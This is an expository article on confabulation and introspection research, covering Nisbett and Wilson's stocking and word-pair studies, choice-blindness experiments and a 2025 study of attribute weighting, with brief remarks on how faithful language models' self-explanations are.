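# Why explanations of one's own decisions drift from the neural process behind them: confirmation bias, primacy, recency and false memory

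## How a decision, its record and its explanation can come apart

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision that someone gives after making it. People give such accounts to friends, doctors, employers and courts, and language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, give them on request about their own answers. Psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades over how well these accounts match what went on in the brain that decided, and researchers now ask the same about artificial networks. Drift, as the word appears here, is the gap between an account and the process it describes. The gap may be there at the first telling, or it may grow as the person tells the story again. (The "drift rate" in mathematical models of decision-making is something else.)

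Suppose a tenant's boiler fails. She searches for heating engineers, gets a list of a dozen firms and rings the one at the top. A week later a neighbour asks why she picked that firm, and she says it had the best reviews.

The process is what happened in her brain in the seconds before she rang: some reading, some comparing, perhaps a pull towards the first name on the page. The record is the information about those seconds that she still has when the neighbour asks, which may be only the firm's name, a high star rating and a feeling of having chosen sensibly. The report is her answer. She can't rerun the process to inspect it, so the report has to come from the record and her other beliefs about how people choose tradesmen.

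Her answer is plausible, but a faithful explanation has to name the factors that produced the decision. Her answer is not faithful if she would have phoned the top firm whatever its reviews.

### What a record can lose

Some information about how a decision was made is lost before any forgetting occurs. Many models of decision circuits contain attractors, which are stable states that a network's activity moves towards from many different starting points. Similarly, a marble on a tray with two hollows rolls into one of them wherever it starts. Its resting position shows which hollow it ended in, but not where it started or whether it nearly went into the other. Once a circuit of this kind has settled on an option, it holds the choice but little information about what determined it.

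In *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, Sober and Steel (2013) make a general point about inferring ancestors from living species. If different past states lead to the same present state, even perfect knowledge of the present cannot tell us which one occurred, and this is true even when the process is deterministic.

A short theorem, the data-processing inequality, covers the cases where the loss is only partial. It uses a quantity called mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures how much one learns on average about X by observing Y, and which is zero when the two are independent. Suppose that the process affects the report only by way of the record. Then

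I(process; report) ≤ I(process; record).

Thinking about a record can't restore information the record lacks. If the tenant's record would be the same whether the reviews or the position on the list swayed her, no report based on that record alone can distinguish the two cases, however honest she is and however long she reflects.

The condition matters, because other traces can restore what one chain has lost. Sober and Steel note that an ancient ancestor with a hundred living descendants may be easier to reconstruct than a more recent one with two. The tenant might have a browser history, or a flatmate who watched her scroll. Retelling can instead lengthen the chain, if next month she remembers her answer to the neighbour better than the choice and bases her new account on that answer. *The Telephone Theorem*, named after the party game of whispered messages, concludes that information survives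 a long chain only if nearly every step passes it on almost perfectly. Players at the end of the line can often still guess the length of the message, but not its content.

People may explain a decision even when they have no record of its cause. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main connection between the two halves of the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) retells a case in which he showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech, and a snow scene to the right hemisphere. When he asked for matching pictures, the patient's right hand pointed to a chicken and the left hand to a snow shovel. The patient said that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed", but the snow scene accounts for the shovel, and the speaking hemisphere had no information about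 it.

### An answer that is usually right

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) proposed that people mostly explain their own judgements by applying a general theory of what causes what, rather than by remembering the process, even when they made the judgement only seconds earlier. They may have learned the theory from their culture or from watching themselves and others, or they may make it up on the spot because the cause seems to resemble the effect. On this view, someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there has asked himself why people enjoy parties, and has used his private knowledge only to check quickly that his worst enemies were absent.

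Nisbett and Wilson did not think such theories are mostly wrong. People make mistakes when they apply a sound theory to a case it does not fit, and an example with invented numbers shows how serious those mistakes can be. Of every 100 people who ring the top firm, 80 do so because of its reviews (cause A) and 20 because it is at the top (cause B). Each person's record points to the true cause 60% of the time and to the other cause 40%.

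| | Reviews were the cause (A) | List position was the cause (B) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record points to A | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| Record points to B | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Among the 44 people whose record points to list position, the reviews were still the cause for 32, so A remains 73% probable (0.32/0.44). Sober and Steel explain that an observation can favour one hypothesis over another yet leave the favoured one improbable. Here the record favours list position by 1.5 to 1 (0.6 to 0.4), which is not enough to outweigh starting odds of 4 to 1 for the reviews.

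So the best guess is always "the reviews". A reporter who always gives that answer is right 80% of the time, but never when list position was the cause. Her report carries no information about her own case, since she would have said the same whatever the cause. Settling which cause was at work would take about 0.72 bits of information (a fair coin toss takes one bit), and the record supplies roughly 0.02 bits.

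With these odds, the best guess follows the record only if the record is right more than 80% of the time. At 90%, a reporter who trusts her record is right in 90 cases out of 100, including 18 of the 20 unusual ones. If her memory then fades until it is right only 60% of the time, her best guess in all 20 unusual cases becomes the conventional cause, without any dishonesty on her part. Nisbett and Wilson predicted much the same on other grounds, arguing that explanations become more stereotyped as the delay between a process and the report of it grows. The result depends on her having to name a single cause. If she could say "probably the reviews, but I'm less sure than usual", her answer would still convey a little of the information in her record.

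*Privileged access* means that a system has information about its own process that an observer of its behaviour lacks. A person can score 80% without any such information, so accuracy alone does not show access. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* extends this caution to introspection training, since people who report their decisions better after a course may only have become better at guessing.

### Two tests

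Experimenters can get round this problem by manipulating a cause and checking whether people mention it when they explain their choice. For example, they could randomise the order of the list of heating firms. If people keep ringing whichever firm is at the top, position is a cause of their choice, whatever they remember about it. Someone who always credits the reviews may often be right in ordinary life, but will be wrong in this experiment whenever position determined the choice.

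One of Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments shows a limit of the manipulation test. They had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later asked them to name, among other things, a detergent. The pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. When asked for their reasons, students almost never mentioned the pairs and said things like "My mother uses Tide". But a rise from 10% to 20% means that about half of the people who gave an intended answer would have given it anyway, and the reasons some of them gave may well have been right. The manipulation shows that a factor influenced the group's answers, but not which people it influenced. Asking people directly doesn't help much, because the question can suggest the answer. When the experimenters asked about the pairs outright, roughly a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably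 had an effect, and for some words more people claimed an influence than the pairs could have influenced.

The other test compares the person's account with that of an observer. Nisbett and Wilson wanted even a very accurate report to count as evidence of introspective awareness only if it was more accurate than an observer's. They described an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows in which women read a job applicant's file and judged her on four qualities. The experimenters varied five details, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The readers then said how each detail had affected each judgement, while observers who had never seen the file guessed the effects from a one-line description. For judgements of intelligence, the readers' accounts correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses 0.98. For liking, sympathy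 and flexibility, the readers' correlations were only −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about as badly. Critics have since disputed the statistics, but the pattern is what one would expect if both groups relied on the same theory of how such judgements are made, and that theory was accurate only for intelligence.

Nearly fifty years later, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants described how they had made their choices more accurately than observers did. They made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine attributes, then said how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reported weights and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 in the first study of homes and 0.57 for films. Matched observers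 saw all of a participant's choices and were paid for accuracy, but their correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

This is decent evidence of some privileged access, and the observers had more information than those in Nisbett and Bellows's study. But deciders may have relied on private theories about themselves that don't come from introspection. Morris and colleagues partly checked this by testing whether observers of similar background did better, and they did not. Conditions were still favourable, because the researchers had told participants at the outset to pay attention to how they chose, and the causes in question were things like size and location, which anyone would accept as reasons for renting a home, unlike the order of a list.

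A reporter who ties with an outsider in the observer comparison may still have a record that holds a trace of the truth. In the 80/20 example, the reporter's record holds such a trace, but it makes no difference to the answer, so the reporter scores 80%, the same as an outsider who knows the odds.

### Confabulation and introspection

Philosophers call an answer like the one about the chicken shed a confabulation. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, prefers to define a confabulation as a story that the speaker sincerely believes but the relevant evidence does not support, whether or not it is true. By that definition, the tenant confabulates if she credits the reviews only because that is how people choose, even if the reviews did cause her choice. The term also covers memories. Bortolotti describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who says he has been married for four months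 when it has been thirty years. When asked how he can have four children, he says he adopted them.

People sometimes invent reasons instead of saying they don't know. Embarrassment can't fully explain this, since they also do it in private notes that they know nobody will read. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* (2018) uses this to argue that people feel obliged to explain their attitudes by motivating reasons (the considerations they believe they acted on), and so give one even when the real explanation is only a cause such as a habit or a bias. The argument also relies on people doing this more readily when explaining themselves than when explaining others, which, as the paper acknowledges, nobody has tested directly.

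Philosophers use "introspection" more narrowly than people do in everyday talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy limits it to learning about one's own mental states as they occur or very shortly afterwards, so a tenant who explains last Sunday's phone call is remembering and inferring. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) uses similar distinctions to argue that sceptics mistake the causes of a decision process for the process itself, and mistake reasoning and retrospection for introspection. This objection may well defend introspection against the sceptics, but it does less to support the tenant's answer, because the neighbour had asked about the cause.

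### Where the error comes in

An error can enter at the decision, in the record or in the report. Decisions can go wrong through evidence weighting, which is how strongly each piece of evidence in a sequence affects the outcome. Primacy gives more influence to early evidence, recency to late evidence, and confirmation bias to evidence that agrees with a judgement already made. Records can lose details or change, and a person with a false memory remembers something that did not happen, or did not happen that way. A report can be wrong even when the record is intact, if the speaker answers from a general theory without consulting the record.

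A bias in the decision makes the explanation false only if the explanation leaves the bias out. If the tenant had told her neighbour "it was first on the list and I was freezing", her explanation would have been accurate, even though that is a poor way to choose an engineer.

Bortolotti distinguishes the errors using imaginary customers based on Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who chose by position but explained their choices by quality. Each customer picks the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and says that it was the brightest. Sylvia believed it was the brightest and chose it for that, so she reports her reason correctly even though her belief about the stockings is false. Roberto chose by position, and his explanation is a confabulation. Swati also chose by position, but she hears "why" as a request to justify the choice and offers a reason that would be good if it were true.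 Bortolotti admits that position may have caused Sylvia's belief about the brightness, in which case her account would be accurate about why she chose the pair but would omit what caused that belief.

These cases all produce the same explanation, so a listener can't tell them apart. It is just as hard to tell from the explanation whether the record of a decision was lost or just not used. Finding out requires examining the inside of the system or using a prompt that retrieves the missing information.

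## Shoppers who chose by position and explained by quality

Bortolotti's imaginary customers have real counterparts. Nisbett and Wilson set up what looked like a consumer survey in a shop, laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. When asked why, they talked about the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. The interviewers then asked whether position could have had an effect, and virtually everyone denied it, many with a worried glance, as though they had misunderstood the question.

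Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident while trying, without success, to sway people's judgements by changing how the clothes smelled. The same bias toward items on the right appeared when 378 people compared four different nightgowns.

Wilson and Nisbett (1978) published more detail in *The Accuracy of Verbal Reports About the Effects of Stimuli on Evaluations and Behavior*. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani quote its figures for the stockings in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*. From left to right, the four pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. With 52 people, that is about 6, 9, 16 and 21 choices, compared with 13 for each pair if the choices had been evenly spread. The sample is small, but if every pair had been equally likely to be chosen, a result this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

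### Why the right-hand pair?

Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers might have a habit of "shopping around", holding off on the garments they see early and favouring those they see later. If the habit is general, people who look from left to right should usually favour items on the right.

Later studies give this mixed support. Nicholas Christenfeld found that when Californian supermarkets stocked the same product in three rows, shoppers took 52% of the items from the middle row, and with four rows they took 71% from the middle two. Nakajima and colleagues repeated the study in Japanese supermarkets and found a mild preference for the right, then a stronger one in a campus cafeteria, where they photographed three bins of disposable chopsticks and had students estimate how many pairs were left. They also mention a study of athletic socks in which the right-side bias appeared only under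 time pressure, a mixed replication of the original effect, and work in real stores that found no horizontal bias.

Nakajima thinks the hand matters more than the eye. In an earlier experiment, he and other colleagues steered people towards using one hand by wrapping a blood-pressure cuff round one arm, supposedly to monitor them. The participants then picked products in a mock shop where each shelf held four identical objects.

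| Setting in Nakajima and colleagues' paper | Share of choices from left to right (%) |
|---|---|
| Stockings, 52 passers-by | 12, 17, 31, 40 |
| Cafeteria chopsticks, three bins | 24, 31, 46 |
| Japanese supermarkets, two rows | 46, 54 |
| Japanese supermarkets, three rows | 30, 34, 36 |
| Japanese supermarkets, four rows | 21, 23, 27, 29 |
| Mock shop, using the right hand | 8, 8, 22, 62 |
| Mock shop, using the left hand | 63, 17, 13, 7 |

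A preference for the last item can't easily explain the bottom row, unless using the left hand also made people look from right to left. But which hand people use may matter less for the stockings, since those shoppers only had to name a pair. Position can clearly affect choices between identical items, though which position people favor seems to depend on the task. The "shopping around" explanation remains a guess about one case.

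### Were the shoppers wrong about their reasons?

In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, a review sceptical of most such influences, Newell and Shanks (2014) argue that the shoppers may have described their decisions correctly. Wilson and Nisbett had confirmed that people inspected the stockings from left to right. A shopper who compares each pair with the one before it, and switches if the new one seems no worse, will finish at the right-most pair. She will have judged quality at every step, and position will have mattered only because it set the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views one flat a day from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's, where it would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced the choice.

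If shoppers followed this rule strictly, all of them would choose the right-most pair, but only 40% did. A looser version fits better. Suppose the shopper compares each new pair with her favourite so far and, because the two are identical, a trivial difference in light or touch decides between them, so each wins half the time. The fourth pair has to win only one comparison, so its chance of being chosen is 1/2. The third has to win two, which gives 1/4, and the first and second each have to win three, which gives 1/8. From left to right, the prediction is 12.5%, 12.5%, 25% and 50%. With 52 people, the observed 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% are well within the range of chance. The calculation assumes no preference for late items and no attraction to the right.

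This shows how sincere comparisons of quality can produce a strong position effect, but it doesn't prove that the shoppers chose that way. Other habits could produce a similar slope, and the rule predicts no bias between two options, where Japanese supermarket shoppers still took 54% from the right. If a shopper did choose that way and said that her pair had the finer knit, she would be like Bortolotti's Sylvia, who was wrong about the stockings but right about her reason for choosing them. She would still be mistaken to deny that position had an effect, because a pair's place in the row did change its chances of being chosen. To tell the two accounts apart, the interviewers would have had to ask whether people had compared the pairs one by one, and Newell and Shanks point out that the interviewers didn't ask this.

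### Hints that people used without knowing it

A similar defence applies to the students who memorised "ocean-moon", named Tide as a detergent and did not mention the word pair. Perhaps the pair brought Tide to mind, and they then chose it because they liked the brand. But nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, so they had not forgotten the cause. Either they had no record of its connection with their answer, or they had one and didn't use it.

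Nisbett and Wilson also describe an older experiment that is harder to explain away. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a laboratory full of poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People quickly found easy solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, but each time Maier asked for a different one. Most then got stuck. After several minutes, Maier casually set one of the cords swinging as he wandered around the room. Typically within 45 seconds, the person tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum, ran to the other cord and waited for the weight to come within reach.

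Maier immediately asked the participants how they had come up with the idea. One answered, "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described thinking of swinging across a river and picturing monkeys in trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of the participants mentioned the moving cord.

Maier also showed some participants a decoy before he gave them the real hint. He twirled a weight on a cord, which he had established did nothing to help people solve the problem. Every one of these participants said that the twirling weight had helped and denied that the swinging cord had played any part. They named a cause that had no effect and rejected the real one seconds after the event, so it is hard to see them as merely reporting a later step in a chain of real causes. Nisbett and Wilson reasoned that if people prefer a plausible decoy when they have one, the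 third of participants who correctly named the swinging cord without seeing a decoy may have named it because it was the most likely candidate. As they acknowledged, this is a single kind of puzzle, and people may find spatial reasoning especially hard to put into words.

### Explanations that outsiders share

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people generally explain themselves by judging whether something seems like a plausible cause of what they did, much as they decide whether a stranger is a librarian by asking how well she fits their picture of librarians. A weight twirling on a string seems like something that would make a person think of tying a weight to a cord. Similarly, knit, weave and sheerness fit most people's picture of why someone would like a pair of stockings, but the pair's position on the table does not.

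If people explain their decisions by applying theories about what influences behavior, outsiders with the same theories should give the same explanations, including the mistaken ones. Nisbett and Wilson collected several cases of this. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had found that the more witnesses an emergency has, the less likely each is to help. Their participants insisted that the other witnesses had not influenced them. Outsiders who read about the experiments also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference.

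In another study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Cutting the description had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect. In the word-pair experiment, outsiders' guesses about which pairs would work correlated positively with the students' own reports, but both correlated slightly negatively with the pairs' actual effects.

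These shared errors probably have a common source. Shared successes would be weaker evidence of one, because two groups can each reach the truth from good information of their own. However, the comparisons were mostly between groups, and averaging can hide private knowledge that differs from person to person. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, a paper on choice blindness, in which people defend choices they never made, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complain that researchers were slow to develop this way of testing introspection. They partly blame how complete the original article looked.

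The theory also predicts that people will explain themselves correctly when the real cause is both obvious and plausible, as when someone dislikes a stranger for hitting him. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be especially likely to miss what they called the mechanics of judgement, such as the order in which things appear, their position, and contrast with whatever came just before. They added that people who knew about these influences would correct for them, and the effects would disappear. That conclusion seems hasty, since a person can know about a bias and still fail to correct for it.

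### Traps, manners and the meaning of "process"

Nisbett and Wilson wrote that they chose their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. Situations chosen this way can't show how often people misexplain themselves in ordinary life. The researchers' poor predictions weaken this objection somewhat. Most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect, many they expected to have no effect mattered, and overall they predicted the results no better than the participants explained them. The objection also applies less to the position effect, which they found by accident, than to the studies they designed around an expected error.

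In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), Adair and Spinner called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective. They also argued that Nisbett and Wilson's data could not withstand an analysis of demand characteristics, which are cues in an experiment that suggest what answer the researcher expects. Nisbett and Wilson had conceded a similar point about the stocking study, where people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. But if many of the shoppers had noticed the effect, it would be surprising that none of them brought it up.

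The deepest objection concerns the word "process". Smith and Miller (1978), who first proposed the defence of the shoppers that Newell and Shanks use, also argued in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and stated their claim in a way no evidence could refute. The original paper gives some grounds for this. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and what they intend, but call all this content. They also count as content the professor's image of monkeys, an intermediate result on the way to the solution, and an acquaintance's report that he had retrieved his mother's maiden name by thinking of his uncle's surname. Even when someone explains himself better than an observer can, they attribute this to access to content. If any step a person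 manages to report can count as content, and "process" means whatever is left, the claim risks being true by definition.

Smith and Miller also reanalysed the experiment with the job applicant's file, in which readers had explained their own judgements no better than outsiders. They found clear evidence that the readers had access to the reasons for their judgements. The original correlations were fragile because they compared group averages across only five details. Newell and Shanks cite several later experiments in which people explained themselves better than observers did. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree with Newell and Shanks that many measures of awareness are weak, but reply that they understate the evidence for unconscious influence.

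### A hundred choices from each person

Nisbett and Wilson described a result that would count against their view. In older studies, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers said how much weight they gave to test scores or company earnings, and their answers partly matched their judgements. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that these experts were repeating what they had been taught. They suggested that, with proper controls, a stockbroker's beliefs about how his neighbour weighs such information might predict his own judgements just as well as his account of himself did.

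Morris and colleagues ran a close relative of that test. Their five studies had 1,144 participants, 723 who made choices and 421 who observed. Each choice set two homes or two films side by side in a table of nine attributes, and the decider had to wait seven seconds before making it. Those who chose films then had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. To work out how each person had chosen, the researchers fitted mathematical models to the choices. In the fullest model the value of an option A is

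V(A) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉,

where each a is the option's score on one attribute and each w is the weight that the person gives it. The option with the higher value tends to win. The other models simplify this. A person might go by a single attribute, might count each attribute as simply in or out, or might register only which option is better on an attribute and ignore by how much. Combining these shortcuts gives six possible methods in all, and only about 40% of people used the full version.

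People reported how they made their choices as well as how heavily they weighted each attribute. The accuracy of their reported weights, measured by average correlation, was 0.80 for homes, 0.57 for films and 0.86 in a repeat of the home study that gave each person a fresh set of pairs. Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half of those choosing homes relied on one attribute, and anyone who could name it got a near-perfect score. Without these people, the averages were still 0.75 for homes, 0.82 in the repeat and 0.52 for films. The correlations for each person's three most heavily weighted attributes were 0.71 for homes, 0.80 in the repeat and 0.42 for films, so people didn't score well only by knowing what they had ignored.

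They did less well at identifying the method they used to choose. In the three studies, 35%, 36% and 47% identified all of it correctly, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. The two scores are on different scales, and the method score is all or nothing, but people seem to have known more about what they cared about than about how they turned it into a choice.

The deciders' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the paid observers' reports did for homes, and five times as much for films. Deciders were also 24% to 35% more likely to name the right method, although on a finer measure of method their advantage for films was too small to be certain. Accuracy varied widely, with some people nearly perfect and others worse than chance. Neither their reasoning ability nor their opinion of their own insight reliably predicted how accurate they were.

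Decision scientists had not expected people to know their weights so well. When Morris and colleagues described the home study to 147 of them, they predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. Senior faculty predicted 0.32, which was lower than graduate students predicted. The experts' average guess for method, 36%, was almost exactly right.

The observer comparison is direct evidence against the suggestion about the stockbroker and his neighbour. Nisbett and Wilson could still reply that people know what they attended to, and that this is mental content rather than a mental process. Deciders might also have remembered how they chose homes in the past. Morris and colleagues found no link between experience of such choices and accuracy, which makes this explanation less likely, but they accept that their data do not rule it out.

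### What each design can detect

The stocking study recorded one choice per person. Like the word-pair study, it shows an influence on the group without identifying the people influenced, and it can't show how any one shopper weighed anything. The pairs were identical, so any difference in quality that people cited was imaginary. Morris and colleagues recorded 100 choices per person, so they could check each account against that person's own behaviour. The homes in their study differed, so the reasons people gave could be true.

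A list of nine attributes also limits what such a study can find. Morris and colleagues shuffled the order of the attributes and of the two options on every trial. This is good practice, but it would mostly have averaged out any pull towards one side, and they did not ask about such a pull. A participant could have been as unaware of the influence of position as the stocking shoppers and still have described her attribute weights almost perfectly. Detecting an order effect in a person or a language model requires varying the order and checking whether the choices differ.

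The two sets of results are therefore compatible. People can know a good deal about how they weighed the features in front of them and still miss an influence they would never think of as a reason. Morris and colleagues suggest combining the two designs in an experiment with subtle visual cues, which can change how people weigh an option's attributes in ways that are hard to predict. If people who had seen such a cue could say how their weighting had changed, a general theory of how people choose homes would not explain their accuracy well.

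## People who gave reasons for choices they had not made

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues at Lund University in Sweden went further than the stocking study by having people explain choices they had not made. They asked people to choose between two pictures, secretly handed them the one they had rejected, and asked why they had picked it. Most people did not object, and many gave reasons. The researchers called this choice blindness, after change blindness, in which people miss large changes to a scene. Unlike the stocking study, this test lets the experimenter compare a single explanation with a single choice.

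### A card trick with two faces

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested 120 people. Each participant saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces, pointed to the more attractive face in each pair, and explained six of the choices. In three of those six, the experimenter had swapped the faces. To do this, he held up the two photographs with a copy of the other face hidden behind each one. After the participant chose, he laid the pictures face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the original with his sleeve. The participant picked up the card and had to explain the choice straight away.

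Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair of faces, some had five, and others had unlimited time. They noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Including swaps that people said they had noticed only when interviewed later, the total was no more than 26%. People noticed somewhat more swaps when they had unlimited time, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. The researchers think even 26% is too high, because a person who catches one swap starts watching for others.

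### Reasons for the wrong face

Three raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, scored each one for emotion, detail and certainty. On average, people explained the swapped choices with as much feeling, detail and confidence as the real ones. The explanations were also about as long, contained as much laughter, and were no more likely to lack a reason. People wondered aloud about their own choice more often after a swap, but in only 5% of explanations.

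In 2006, Johansson et al. compared 391 explanations from another 80 people, some for choices they had made and some for choices that had been swapped. The experimenters had nodded and prompted some participants to keep talking for up to a minute, in case longer answers revealed differences between the two kinds of explanation. The researchers counted words and used latent semantic analysis, which measures how similar texts are from the words that tend to occur together, but still found very few differences.

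Some explanations could only have come from the card in the person's hand, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman gave dark hair as the reason. Others had to come from the original choice, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn on the card. People in this second group still had some record of their first choice and used it without objecting to the swap. Many explanations mentioned only things like a nose or a personality, which would fit either face.

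Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is normal and that we need an argument for believing an explanation is truthful. People gave similar explanations for real and swapped choices, which is consistent with this possibility but doesn't prove it. Suppose people always look at the card and describe what they find attractive about it. After a real choice, they will often be right, because whatever pleases them now probably pleased them a few seconds ago. After a swap, the same method produces a false explanation that sounds just as good. A listener therefore can't use confidence or detail to tell which explanations are true, but many explanations of real choices may still be true.

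### Choosing the swapped face again

A false account can change what a person later remembers and prefers. In a 2008 study with faces and abstract patterns, Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom found that people often remembered the swapped picture as their own choice in a memory test afterwards.

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues then looked at later choices. They repeated the card trick with 40 people, who explained six choices, including three swapped ones. After each explanation, the participants rated both faces from 1 to 10. They then went through all 15 pairs again without swaps and rated every face on its own. The participants detected a third of the swaps, counting those they mentioned only at the end.

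After a real choice, people rated the face they had chosen 1.49 points above the other. After a swap, they rated their original choice 0.35 points below the face they had rejected. In the second round, they repeated their original choice 93% of the time if the experimenter had given them the right card, but only 57% of the time after a swap. When they had not detected the swap, they repeated it 44% of the time, so they chose the face they had first rejected more often than their original choice. In the final ratings, they again rated their original choice higher, but by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.2 points for pairs without a swap.

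People might have come to like the rejected face more because they spent longer looking at it. To test this, the researchers openly gave 20 other people either the chosen or the rejected face to look at for ten seconds. Those people repeated their choice 88% of the time after looking at the chosen face and 78% after looking at the rejected one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a matching group of 20 who went through the card trick, the figures were 83% after real choices and 62% after swaps. Extra looking therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, but the groups were too small to rule out that it explains part of it.

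The researchers favour self-perception as the explanation, in which people work out what they like partly from what they think they chose. But everyone who received a swapped card also had to explain why they had chosen it, so the experiment could not separate the effect of believing they had made the choice from the effect of defending it.

### Arguing for a political answer one did not give

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tried to separate the two. In two experiments, 140 and 232 people used a tablet to mark, on a line from 0 to 100, how far they agreed with 12 political statements, such as a proposal to return Swedish schools to state control. The software then secretly moved two of each person's answers across the midpoint, turning agreement into disagreement or the reverse. An experimenter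 went through four answers with each person, including the two that had been moved.

The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to read out each statement and say what their mark meant, and the other half to explain their answer as well. Participants could press a button to change a mark, and the experimenter reminded them of this if they hesitated. Participants corrected about half of the moved answers in both experiments. They rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later.

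The table gives the average shift towards the false answer, in points on the 100-point line. Each average is the sum of the effects that the researchers estimated from both experiments together.

| What happened to the false answer | A few minutes later | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected, no explanation required | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Corrected, explanation required | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Accepted, no explanation required | 19.6 | 10.5 |
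| Accepted, explanation required | 30.3 | 20.2 |

People who accepted a false answer without having to defend it shifted their ratings about 17 points further than people who corrected one, and about 9 points further after a week. Those who also had to argue for the false answer shifted roughly 10 points more both times. A week later, people's ratings of the false answers they had accepted were on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original answer 41% of the time in the first experiment and 47% in the second, compared with 12% and 17% for answers the software had not changed.

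The overall effect of the false feedback is well supported because the software chose at random which answers to move. Across corrected and accepted answers together, people shifted about 12 or 13 points further on moved answers than on untouched ones after a few minutes, and about 5 to 7 points further after a week.

The effect of explaining is less certain. Participants decided which false answers to accept, and those who had to explain corrected more of them (53% against 44% in the first experiment, 56% against 46% in the second). The false answers that remained in that group may therefore have concerned opinions that were easier to change. Across all moved answers, the people who had to explain shifted only about 3 points more than the others, too little to distinguish from chance. However, people's initial confidence in an answer did not predict how far they later shifted, which makes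 the possible selection of easily changed opinions a less serious problem.

In the second experiment, people spent between 36 and 255 seconds on their explanations. For accepted answers, Strandberg and colleagues found no link between this time and how far people's views shifted, although one might be expected if arguing causes the shift. They did find a link for corrected answers. They suspect that people who corrected an answer had often begun defending the false position before they backtracked, and that even this brief defence affected their views.

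The researchers do not regard the participants as irrational. A tablet normally shows what a person has just entered on it, so it is reasonable to trust the answer it displays. A person who is asked again remembers both the first answer and the one on the tablet. Someone who trusts both memories equally should answer about halfway between them, which is roughly what people did a few minutes later.

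### Swaps that people noticed and did not mention

These studies mostly rely on people to say when something is wrong. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi and colleagues (2025) tested for what they call covert detection, in which people notice a swap but don't mention it. In their first experiment, 41 people looked at pairs of colour photographs and guessed which of the two had scored higher in a photography contest. In 8 of 30 trials, the computer then displayed the rejected photograph as their choice. They looked at it for five seconds while an eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen with surprise, and then explained the choice. At the end, the researchers revealed the trick, gave people a sheet showing all 30 pairs and asked them to mark the swapped ones.

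People had objected aloud to 56% of the swaps, but they later marked 84% on the sheet. They marked 115 of the 138 swaps they had clearly let pass, and they rarely marked a pair that the computer had not swapped. Ten people had never objected, yet they marked nearly seven of their eight swaps on average. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Other participants had suspected they had pressed the wrong key. One was visibly startled by the first two swaps but still gave reasons for choosing the pictures.

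The second experiment used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, much like those in the Lund studies, and its results were less clear. The 23 participants objected aloud to 60% of the swaps. Of the 68 swaps they did not object to, they later marked only 20 (29%) on the sheet. But they also marked only 53% of the swaps they had objected to, so the sheet does not capture many of the swaps people noticed.

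A rough correction is possible. Suppose that people who noticed a swap and kept quiet would also mark 53% of those swaps, and that people mark 9% of the swaps they did not notice, which is how often they wrongly marked untouched pairs. If x is the share of unmentioned swaps that they noticed, then

0.53x + 0.09(1 − x) = 0.29,

which makes x a little under half. This could be too high, because people can also work out a swap afterwards. Someone who remembers describing one face, but now clearly prefers the other, may conclude that the computer must have switched them. Grassi and colleagues accept that such inferences may have affected the answers on the sheet.

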